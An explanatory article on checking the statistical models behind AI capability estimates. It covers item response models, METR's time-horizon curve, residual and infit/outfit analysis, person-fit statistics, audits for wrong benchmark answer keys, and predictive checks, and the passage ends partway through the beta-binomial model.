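# Checking the statistical model behind AI capability estimates

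## From test results to a capability estimate

A capability estimate is a number that describes how well an AI system does some kind of work, such as an ability score, a place on a capability index, or the length of task that the system finishes half the time. Analysts get this number by fitting a statistical model to the test results. The model is a mathematical description of how the results arise. It contains unknown quantities that analysts estimate from the data, and the capability estimate is one of them. Model checking means finding out whether the model describes the results well enough for how people use the estimate.

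AI researchers use "model" for the AI as well as for a statistical description. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the word only for the statistical description, which avoids much confusion. The AI, together with its tools and settings, is then called the system.

A capability estimate starts with a table in which each row lists one attempt's system, its task (or item, if it is a single benchmark question), and whether it passed. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, has a suite of about 230 tasks and usually gives each system eight attempts at each one.

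### Why the share of passes is not enough

The obvious summary of such a table is the share of attempts that passed. Adding an error bar to even this share requires a simple statistical model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population, so that the share of passes estimates the system's skill on the whole population. With *n* independent pass/fail questions and an observed share *s*, the standard error is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). For example, 80 passes in 100 questions give a share of 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

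Most benchmark tables at the time had no error bars. Miller recommended that researchers compute standard errors and adjust them when questions come in related groups. He suggested reducing noise by sampling several answers per question or by using the probabilities a system assigns to its possible answers. He also advised them to compare two systems question by question rather than by their totals, and to work out in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the difference they care about.

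Pass rates are hard to compare when two systems have taken different tests. Suppose system A passes 80% of an easy set of tasks and system B passes 50% of a hard set. A's pass rate is higher, but that doesn't show A is more capable, because its tasks were easier. Now suppose a third system, C, took both sets and passed 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. C's odds of passing (passes per failure) fall from 9 to 3/7, a factor of 21. If the hard set lowers every system's odds by the same factor, A's odds of 4 on the easy set become 4/21 on the hard set, a pass rate of about 16%, far below B's 50%. This calculation compares two systems with no test in common and forecasts A's result on tasks it never tried, but it relies on that factor being the same for every system.

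Real tables are missing far more scores than this one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table.

### Four models

The arithmetic with A, B and C is the Rasch model, the simplest of the item response models that exam designers use to estimate ability and difficulty together. It gives the chance that system *j* passes item *i* as

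$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta_j - d_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the system's ability, *d* is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one that is a unit ahead passes 73% of the time. The two-parameter model adds a slope *a* for each item:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - d_i)\big)$$

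An item with a slope of 2 separates strong from weak systems more sharply, so the same one-unit lead of ability over difficulty gives an 88% chance of success. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the analyst has to set the zero point by convention, and a score of 2.6 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

A hierarchical logistic regression is useful when results fall into groups, such as subject areas, and some groups have few results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, use a version that in simplified notation reads

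$$k_g \sim \text{Binomial}(n_g, p_g), \qquad \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = \eta_g, \qquad \eta_g \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau)$$

Group *g* has *k* passes in *n* attempts. Its log-odds of a pass, η, come from a bell curve shared by all the groups. The fit also estimates the curve's centre, μ, and spread, τ. The less data a group has, the further its estimate moves from its own pass rate towards the common centre. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It matters most for agent tests, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and an analyst may have fewer than 20 results.

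The hierarchical model also changes what "overall" performance means. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model gives the two subjects equal weight, so its overall estimate falls midway between them. Both averages are defensible, but they measure different things.

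METR's time horizon drops the estimated difficulties. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used the time that skilled people need for a task in their place. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

with *h* and *b* fitted separately for each system. This is ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, written without the logarithm. When *t* equals *h* the right-hand side is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks grow. To get the 80% horizon, set the right-hand side to 0.8, which requires (*t*/*h*)^*b* = 1/4, and solve:

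$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1. The 80% horizon depends much more on the slope than the 50% horizon does. If the slope were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes.

An index that combines many benchmarks can reuse the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. Ho and colleagues write

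$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

for the score of system *m* on benchmark *b* (here a label, not METR's slope), where *C* is the system's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They choose the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones by least squares, and they fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with regularly updated data as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

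### What the models assume

All four rest on assumptions that the data can contradict, though some are much easier to test than others.

- The curve has the right shape. An S-curve that runs from 0 to 1 is wrong at the bottom for a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, and wrong at the top for a benchmark with faulty answer keys. Ho and colleagues note both problems. METR's curve also depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from 2 minutes to 4 should lower a system's odds by the same factor as going from 2 hours to 4.
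- Results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. Eight attempts by one system at one task should then behave like eight tosses of the same coin, and two tasks from one family (a 3×3 and a 5×5 crossword, say) should have nothing further in common. METR gives tasks from large families less weight, which limits their influence without making them independent. The hierarchical model can absorb some of the dependence within groups, if the analyst has picked the right groups and a bell curve describes how they differ.
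- One number describes a system's ability. This is what allowed C's results to stand in for A's. Ho and colleagues say outright that it is false and adopt it for simplicity. A hierarchical model can estimate a separate level for each subject, but within a subject it makes much the same simplification.
- The difficulty measure is sound. Item response models learn difficulty from the systems' own results, so a sparse table leaves it uncertain. METR's curve treats human time as known exactly. Nguyen and Fithian report that the times typically rest on about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's value instead.
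- New tasks resemble the old ones. Miller's infinite population of questions is this assumption in its purest form. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so a forecast for a month-long project relies on the curve alone.

### Error bars, convergence, fit and validity

People often offer evidence about one of these as if it settled another.

An error bar shows how much an estimate would vary if the model were right and someone repeated the exercise with fresh data. If the model is wrong, the error bar can be wrong too. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The formula for independent questions gave a standard error of 0.44, while a formula that allows for shared passages gave 1.34 on the same data, about three times as large. The first error bar was too narrow because the formula wrongly assumed independence, which no one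 could have told from the bar alone. METR gets its intervals from a bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect the chance involved in which tasks are in the suite. They don't account for errors in the human times, or for the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong shape, since every refit uses the same one.

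Convergence checks test whether the algorithm has solved the problem it was given, and even a badly wrong model can pass them. Bayesian models like those in HiBayES usually have no exact solution, so a computer draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain plausible after seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues run four independent chains of samples and check that the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat close to 1), that there are few or no numerical failures, and that there are enough effectively independent samples. They also list posterior predictive checks among the ways to assess convergence, but those checks compare simulated data with real data and so test the model's fit. Errors can also lie in the software. METR discovered in 2026 that its software had been solving a slightly different problem from the intended one, with a penalty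 that flattened the curves. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Fit is how closely the results match the fitted model's predictions. Nguyen and Fithian took each set of repeated attempts by one system at one task and measured how often all the attempts in a set had the same outcome. If the attempts were independent and followed the fitted success curve, this would happen in about 60% of the sets, but it happened in 83%. The independence assumption therefore fails badly, though, as they note, the success curve could still be correct on average.

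A capability estimate is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for validity includes whether the tasks represent real work, whether human time means the same thing from one task to the next, and whether human time predicts success at all. Statistical checks can address parts of this list, but mostly not whether the tasks represent real work. A curve could pass through every point on a suite of well-specified, automatically scored tasks and still be a poor guide to work with vague goals and no scorer. METR likewise treats the meaning of its metric as separate from the choice of curve.

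### Criticism before estimation

The idea that an analyst should try to discredit a model before using it is much older than AI benchmarks. In 1976, the statistician George Box described scientific learning as alternating between theory and practice, and he put the idea in mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). The analyst alternates between estimation and criticism. In estimation, she accepts the model for the time being and works out its unknown quantities. In criticism, she looks for signs that the data could not plausibly have come from the model, and if she finds them, she builds a better one. Box (1982) argued that much of the disagreement between schools of statistics goes away once people recognize that estimation and criticism are different kinds of inference.

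Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, show where each job gets its material. Write *y* for the data, φ for all the unknown quantities and *M* for the model. Then

$$p(y, \varphi \mid M) = p(\varphi \mid y, M)\; p(y \mid M)$$

The first factor on the right is the posterior distribution, which is used for estimation. The second is the predictive distribution, which describes the data expected under the model before any are seen. Model criticism means comparing the real data with this predictive distribution. If the real data would be very improbable under the model, the posterior still exists and may look precise, but it describes the quantities of a model that may be irrelevant. Because one overall test doesn't show what went wrong, Bailey and Box prefer separate checks of particular assumptions, and they start with the residuals, the differences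 between observed and expected results.

They could check the prior assumptions in their worked example but not the residuals, because the textbook it came from printed only summary figures for its ten observations. Anyone who has a published capability score without the table of attempts behind it has the same problem.

How much weight the criticism deserves depends on how the estimate will be used. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend in time horizons more than the horizon of any single system, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the systems together and mostly preserves the slope of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems. This hardly affects comparisons between systems, because the refitted ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's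 horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). But it matters a lot for claims in minutes, since some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's original curve is therefore adequate for judging which of two systems is stronger, but not for deciding whether a system has reached a ten-minute horizon at which its developer has promised extra safeguards.

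## Residual analysis of items, tasks and systems

Bailey and Box began their criticism of a model with the residuals, and for pass/fail results these take only a few lines to define. Write *y* = 1 if an attempt passes and *y* = 0 if it fails, and *p* for the chance of a pass under the fitted model. The raw residual is *y* − *p*. Results vary more when *p* is near one half than when it is near 0 or 1, so analysts usually divide by the standard deviation of a single result:

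$$z = \frac{y-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Statisticians call this the standardised residual, or Pearson residual.

One attempt's residual is almost useless. If *p* is 0.5, *z* can only be +1 or −1. If *p* is 0.9, a pass gives +0.33 and a failure gives −3, which looks alarming, yet a correct model expects one such failure in every ten attempts. Analysts therefore pool attempts that the model treats alike. They may sort them by predicted probability, to see whether attempts with a predicted 70% chance really do pass about 70% of the time, or by task length, to see where along the curve the errors fall. A group of *n* attempts with the same *p* and *k* passes has the residual

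$$z = \frac{k-np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

If the model is right, the attempts are independent, and the group isn't tiny, this number roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±2 should be uncommon.

### A worked example with four task lengths

Suppose a system makes 40 attempts at each of four task lengths. Fitting METR's curve by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed results most probable, gives a 50% horizon *h* of 90 minutes and a slope *b* of 1.

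| Task length | Passes out of 40 | Share passed | Expected passes | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32 | 80% | 36 | −2.1 |
| 30 minutes | 34 | 85% | 30 | +1.5 |
| 90 minutes | 24 | 60% | 20 | +1.3 |
| 270 minutes | 6 | 15% | 10 | −1.5 |

The expected passes add up to 96, and so do the real ones. That is no evidence for the curve, because a maximum-likelihood fit of this kind always matches the total. The squared residuals add up to 10.3, which is the Pearson statistic. Four bands minus two fitted quantities leave 2 degrees of freedom, and a correct curve would produce a statistic this large with probability of about 0.006 if the attempts are independent. (Repeated attempts at one task tend to agree with each other, so the true probability is probably higher.)

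Only one residual is larger than 2, but the order of the signs shows that the curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. The system's success rate stays roughly flat, at 80 to 85%, for tasks of up to half an hour, then drops steeply. A curve that has to start at 100% and has only one slope can't fit both the plateau and the drop, so it declines gently throughout. A tool that crashes occasionally, or a scorer that rejects some correct work, would produce this kind of plateau.

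The poor fit matters most for the 80% horizon. The fitted curve puts it at 90 × ¼ = 22.5 minutes, yet the system passed 85% of the 30-minute attempts. At 10 minutes, however, the curve overestimates the success rate, predicting 90% when the system achieved 80%.

Letting the curve level off below 100% removes most of the misfit. A ceiling of 84% with a slope of about 2.2 predicts the number of passes in each band to within two, and it moves the 80% horizon to about 35 minutes and the 50% horizon to about 115 minutes. With three unknowns and four bands, a good fit is almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the ceiling is real. A ceiling of 79% would also be compatible with the results on short tasks, and the system would then have no 80% horizon. These 160 attempts are not enough to choose between the two ceilings.

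Analysts can also compare residuals with a variable that the model leaves out. METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took each task's observed success rate, subtracted the rate predicted from the task's length, and plotted the difference against a "messiness" score (roughly, how much the task lacks the tidy set-up of a benchmark problem). Messier tasks tended to have lower success rates than predicted. Tasks of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty for AI systems, and a time horizon measured mostly on tidy tasks probably overstates what the same system can do with messy ones.

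### Infit and outfit

Educational testers have used residuals like these for decades. They arrange the residuals in a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. Each column shows how well the model describes an item, and each row shows how well it describes a person. The table can be read the same way when the test takers are AI systems.

The most direct way to check an item is to group the systems by estimated ability and plot the share of each group that passed the item alongside the item's fitted curve. If weak systems pass more often than the curve predicts, they may be guessing. If the observed shares stay flat or fall as ability rises, the item may test something different from the rest of the benchmark, or its answer key may be wrong. *The Schizotypal Ambivalence Scale*, an analysis of a psychological questionnaire, summarises the gap between the observed and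 fitted curves as a root-mean-square difference in probability. It uses published thresholds that treat a gap below 0.02 as negligible and one of 0.08 or more as large.

Nobody can inspect thousands of such pictures, so testers rely on two averages of squared residuals. Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis*, a manual page for a Rasch analysis program, defines them in a way that for one item and *N* systems amounts to

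$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_j^2, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum_j (y_j-p_j)^2}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Both should be close to 1 if the model holds. A value of 1.4 means the results vary 40% more than the model predicts, and a value well below 1 means they vary much less than it predicts.

Outfit and infit weight unexpected results differently. Suppose 100 systems try an item and one of them fails despite a 99% chance of passing. Its squared standardised residual is 99, so the failure adds 0.99 to the outfit and roughly doubles it. In the infit, the same failure adds 0.98 to the numerator. If the denominator is 15, the infit rises by less than 0.07. Outfit is therefore sensitive to rare, very unexpected results, while infit is more sensitive to misfit among systems whose ability is close to the item's difficulty, where each attempt carries the most information.

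The same formulas work for one test taker across many items. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, calculated both for typical strings of 16 results, ordered from the easiest item to the hardest:

| Results, easiest item first | Likely explanation | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110110110100000 | As the model expects | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1111111100000000 | Too orderly | 0.3 | 0.5 |
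| 0111111110000000 | A careless slip | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1111111000000001 | A lucky guess | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1111000011110000 | Special knowledge | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0000000011111111 | Miscoded results | 12.6 | 4.3 |

A single slip on the easiest item nearly quadruples the outfit and leaves the infit at its ideal value. The test taker with special knowledge, who fails four items of medium difficulty but passes four harder ones, has almost normal values for both statistics. An analyst who looked only for large values would miss this test taker's unusual pattern.

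The cut-offs are conventions and are not well settled. Linacre's *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* treats values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement. *A Rasch analysis of the High Potential Trait Indicator* uses 0.6 to 1.4, and *The Schizotypal Ambivalence Scale* flags anything above 1.15 because its sample is large. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) cites a complaint that physics education researchers disagree about the acceptable range, sometimes within one study.

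Many programs also convert infit and outfit into a t-statistic, which measures how surprising the value is rather than how large. *Rasch fit statistics and sample size considerations for polytomous data* found that these t-statistics grew with the number of respondents, while the infit and outfit averages barely changed. In a large sample, a t-statistic will therefore flag trivial misfit. *Using Rasch measurement theory to assess the psychometric properties* of a depression scale addresses this by repeating the tests on ten random samples of 540 people.

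An analyst can set a more principled cut-off by simulating results from the fitted model for a test of the same size and seeing what values occur. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), such simulations gave an average infit of 0.88, so even the ideal value of 1 was slightly too high for that test. An AI system answered a 14-item questionnaire in the role of many different people, and the study compared its answers with a Rasch model fitted to human respondents. The human infit values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. For 12 of the 14 items, the AI's values were between 0.45 and 0.68, because its answers followed each persona's level much more closely than a real person's would. The other two items, on malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78 because the system treated malware scanning as far harder than people had reported.

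Linacre warns that values below 0.5 can make a test seem more reliable than it is. These low values are easy to ignore because they don't look like a problem. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* mentions that a common cause is items not being independent of each other. An AI benchmark with many near-duplicate questions could have this problem.

Infit and outfit are fit statistics for the Rasch model. *Psychometric validation of the informed consent assessment scale using item response theory* notes that analysts don't routinely apply them to the two-parameter model. That model's item slopes account for much of the misfit these statistics would otherwise detect.

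### Systems that fail easy items and pass hard ones

Testers call the check along a row "person fit". It looks for patterns of answers that the model considers unlikely for anyone of that ability. In an exam, according to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, such a pattern may come from guessing, cheating or an unusual approach to the questions. The simplest measure counts the pairs of items in which the test taker failed the easier and passed the harder. A more common one starts from the log-likelihood of the whole pattern,

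$$\ell = \sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

and then subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means that the pattern is much less likely than a typical one. This statistic goes by *lz* or *Zh*. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains that it is most sensitive to random answering and less so to other oddities.

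Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, analysed 71 AI systems' answers to medical exam questions. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of 11 topics and flagged any combination of system and topic with *Zh* below −1.96. If *Zh* followed a standard normal distribution, this cut-off would flag about 2.5% of ordinary patterns by chance, or around 20 of the 781 combinations. Flags appeared at every level of ability but were much more common among weak systems. Most of the flagged weak systems had correctly answered three or more very hard questions, defined as those that fewer than a fifth of systems got right.

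Luo and colleagues also compared success rates across bands of difficulty. The success rate of Mistral 7B, a weak system, fell from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest, as the statistical model predicts. A version of CodeLlama, however, scored higher on medium questions (13.7%) than on easy ones (9.6%). They attribute such reversals to systems responding to the surface format of a question, but add that the cause in any one system is still unknown. CodeLlama's reversal may instead reflect a scoring problem. Both of its scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that many of its answers weren't in a form the scoring script could read.

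Their full list of systems with reversals needs more caution than the *Zh* flags, because it includes any rise from one band to the next, even of half a percentage point or less, and chance alone will produce many rises that small. But large reversals do undermine the ability score. Two systems with the same score should do about equally well on easy questions, and someone who deploys a system for routine work relies on this.

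### Finding wrong answer keys

When strong systems fail an item more often than weak ones, the most obvious explanation is that the strong systems are right and the answer key is wrong. The item's difficulty alone does not easily explain this pattern.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this kind of analysis to search for flawed items. If the Rasch model holds, every item's pass rate rises with ability, so systems that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. They looked for items that didn't fit this pattern, using between 40 and 91 systems on each of nine benchmarks, and gave the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark to expert reviewers. On the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 items (84%). Some flaws were in the scoring rather than the question. For a question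 about the price of popsicles in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Such errors can reorder a ranking. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier clean-up of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. Rankings are especially vulnerable when nearly every model scores close to 100%, since most of the remaining "failures" may be errors in the benchmark.

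Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did a larger audit, with 114 systems from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and others asked which of several answers to a prompt was best. They used a four-parameter model,

$$P(\text{pass}) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

which adds a floor *c* and a ceiling *d* to the two-parameter curve. For a good item, a very able system should almost always agree with the key, so *d* should be near 1. Land and Bikel first estimated the systems' abilities from 16,300 items that broadly agreed with the overall ranking. Holding those abilities fixed, they then fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. In the second fit the curve slopes downwards, so that more able systems agree with the key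 less often. If the downward curve explained the results better, they flagged the item.

This happened for 874 items. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other systems' arguments for and against each key and decide whether the key was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Leaving aside matters of taste, it judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. It judged the key either wrong or a matter of taste for 81% of all 874 items, compared with 3% of unflagged items. One flagged question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The key is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

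About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm by this standard, but the standard is questionable. GPT-5.4 is a strong system and may make the same mistakes as the strong systems whose disagreement raised the flags. Removing it from the 114 systems hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out a mistake that the strong systems all make. Land and Bikel also reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a key correct where "a matter of taste" would have been the better verdict.

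The clearest examples of possible false alarms come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because experts wrote and checked these questions, Land and Bikel assumed that all the keys were correct, but the audit still flagged six of 165. Their explanation is that weak systems guess at random on these questions, while stronger ones understand enough to fall for a well-designed wrong option, which produces the same pattern of results as a wrong key. The flag rate of 3.6% is not far below the 4.6% for all items together, so either GPQA has more wrong keys than its reputation suggests or the method is less trustworthy on very hard questions. The results alone can't show which, and Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

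The method also cannot assess an item if every system gives the same answer to it, because there is no slope to estimate and the item drops out of the fit. On 27 such items, all the answer-writing systems disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel read these items one by one and judged 22 of the keys to be wrong.

Residual checks on items need many test takers, and AI evaluations often have too few. With all 114 systems, 98% of the top 100 flags were correct by GPT-5.4's standard. This share fell to 90% with 29 systems and to 71% with 7. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations, because systems from one developer tend to make the same mistakes.

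Flagged items can also reveal unusual systems. Skywork-Reward V2, a system trained to score other systems' answers, agreed with the suspicious keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar systems. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which because the training data aren't public.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two-hour tasks

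A large residual may reflect a bad item, a poorly fitting curve or chance, and with few tasks it can be impossible to tell which. METR's time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet became a public example in late 2025, when the LessWrong forum post *How to game the METR plot* examined the results by task length. The system passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. Its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The zero at two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down, and according to the post, the curve ran below the 95% intervals of the observed success rates for tasks of half an hour to an hour and for those of one to two hours.

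That zero came from six tasks. A curve with a 59-minute horizon and a slope of 1 gives a 26% chance of success at 170 minutes, near the middle of the band. If each task counts as one independent trial, the probability of six failures in a row is about 17%. If each of eight attempts per task counts separately, the probability of 48 straight failures is below one in a million. Attempts at the same task are far from independent, so the first figure is much closer to the truth, and chance remains a plausible explanation.

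The post's author favours an explanation based on the items. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and he or she suspects that Anthropic, the system's developer, had avoided training on such a dangerous skill. On this view, the zero reflects a gap in one subject and has little to do with task length. The author also blames the assumed logistic curve, and suggests that METR's famous exponential trend follows almost automatically from it.

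Commenters tested this last claim in several replies. A METR employee, speaking for himself, refitted the data with a cruder curve and still got exponential growth, though some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge. Another commenter had dropped the assumed curve shape. For each task length on a fine grid, he estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length only, and kept every length at which he couldn't reject a rate of 50%. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, and the trend was similar. The intervals are wider because the local method estimates the 50% point from only the few tasks nearby, whereas a logistic fit also uses one-minute and eight-hour tasks. The trend is similar because it spans so many doublings that even a factor-of-two error in one system's horizon barely changes it.

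The evidence is against the post's claim about the trend, but its complaint about individual horizons holds. METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered for comparing the leading systems of 2025. The tasks' topics were public, and many tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, where developers had their own reasons to train their systems intensively. Passing one or two more of these tasks could raise a system's horizon noticeably. A co-author of the METR paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were near the top of his list of reasons people over-interpret the time horizon.

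## Predictive checks and repeated attempts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on the two-to-four-hour tasks could be bad luck if each task counts as one trial, but that is unlikely if each attempt counts as one. To interpret a residual, an analyst needs to know how much results would vary if the statistical model were right. The analyst can find out by using the fitted model to simulate many tables of results, with the same tasks and numbers of attempts as the real table, and checking whether the real table is unusual among them. Statisticians call this a predictive check.

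The most common version is the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw one set of values for the model's unknown quantities from the posterior distribution.
2. Use those values to simulate a complete replicate data set, laid out like the real one.
3. Compute a test quantity, which is a number that describes one feature of the data, such as the share of passes.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times, with a fresh draw each time, so that uncertainty about the unknown quantities carries over into the simulations.
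5. Compare the test quantity in the real data with its simulated values.

Writing *T* for the test quantity, *y* for the real data and *y*<sup>rep</sup> for a replicate, the posterior predictive p-value is

$$p = \Pr\{T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\}$$

In practice this is the share of simulated data sets in which the test quantity is at least as large as in the real data. A value close to 0 means the real data have more of the feature than the model readily produces, and a value close to 1 means they have less. Both are signs of misfit.

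Like the t-statistics for infit and outfit, a p-value can flag a trivial discrepancy when the data set is large. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which fitted models to the choices of people and AI systems, therefore measured the size of the discrepancy. It simulated 2,000 data sets per group and compared them with the observed data on three group averages: the rate of choosing to work, the rate of switching between choices and the payoff. If more than 97.5% of the simulated values were within 0.05 of the observed value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical model had reproduced that average well enough for practical purposes. If fewer than 2.5% were, it had failed, and anything in between was undecided. Because the check used only group averages, it could miss a model that gets them right but misjudges how much participants differ.

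A prior predictive check follows the same steps but draws the unknown quantities from the prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Box's form of criticism compares the real data with these simulations. Analysts can also run the simulations before any data exist, to see whether their assumptions imply absurd results. For example, an analyst who wants a neutral prior for a system's log-odds of success might pick a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Although wide, this prior favours extreme success rates, with about three quarters of its probability on rates below 5% or above 95%.

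Priors can also be too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks in HiBayES, and one of their models shows why these checks are useful. Their binomial model for agent tasks shifts the log-odds of success up or down for each task, and the prior for the spread of these shifts is half a bell curve with a scale of 0.5. At a spread of 0.5, a system that averages 50% would have success rates between 27% and 73% on most tasks, and only about one task in a hundred would give the same outcome ten times out of ten. Agent tasks often behave very differently. A large data set can pull the estimated spread far from such a prior, but 20 results may not be enough.

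### Ten tasks with ten attempts each

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks. It passes five of the tasks every time and fails the other five every time. The simplest statistical model gives all 100 attempts the same chance of passing. With a flat prior, the posterior for that chance is centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

The first test quantity is the share of passes. The simulated data sets have 50 passes on average, the real one has 50, and the p-value is about 0.53. The model passes this check, but it was almost certain to, because the fit matches the total number of passes, as in the example with four task lengths. If the system had passed 90 attempts out of 100, the p-value would still have been about 0.5.

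Now count the tasks on which all ten attempts had the same outcome. With a chance *p* of passing, this happens on any one task with probability

$$p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}$$

which is about 0.002 when *p* is one half and about 0.003 when averaged over the posterior. Ten tasks should therefore yield about 0.03 all-or-nothing tasks. Some 97% of the simulated data sets contain none, and the real data set has ten. No practical number of simulations would produce another one like it.

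The model's count of all-or-nothing tasks is wrong, and its error bar is too small. Treating the 100 attempts as independent gives the 50% pass rate a standard error of 0.05. Treating each task's pass rate as one observation gives 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, though this figure is still rough because there are only 10 tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard errors like these, which rely on large samples, are unreliable for small benchmarks and usually too small.

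The larger error bar is right for claims about a wider population of tasks, because these 100 attempts carry no more information about that population than ten would. If someone only wants to know how the system does on these ten tasks, the single-probability model's 0.05 is too large, because repeating the whole test would almost certainly give about 50% again.

An analyst who checked only the mean would have found no problem with the model and published the wrong error bar. The test quantity should therefore reflect whatever the intended use depends on. An error bar for a population of tasks depends on how much the tasks differ, so the check needs a quantity that is sensitive to those differences.

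### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

Data are overdispersed when they vary more than the assumed distribution allows. With *n* independent attempts and a single probability *p* of passing, the number of passes on a task has variance *np*(1−*p*). The ten-task data have ten times this variance.

The beta-binomial model allows for the extra variation by giving each task its own success rate. The rates come from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1:

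$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu,\ \kappa(1-\mu)\big), \qquad k_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_i)$$

Here μ is the average success rate and κ, the concentration, sets how tightly the tasks' rates cluster around it. A very large κ gives every task nearly the same rate, and the model turns back into the ordinary binomial. A κ close to 0 pushes the rates towards 0 and 1. The probability of *k* passes on a task has an exact formula,

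$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B\big(k+\kappa\mu,\ n-k+\kappa(1-\mu)\big)}{B\big(\kappa\mu,\ \kappa(1-\mu)\big)}$$

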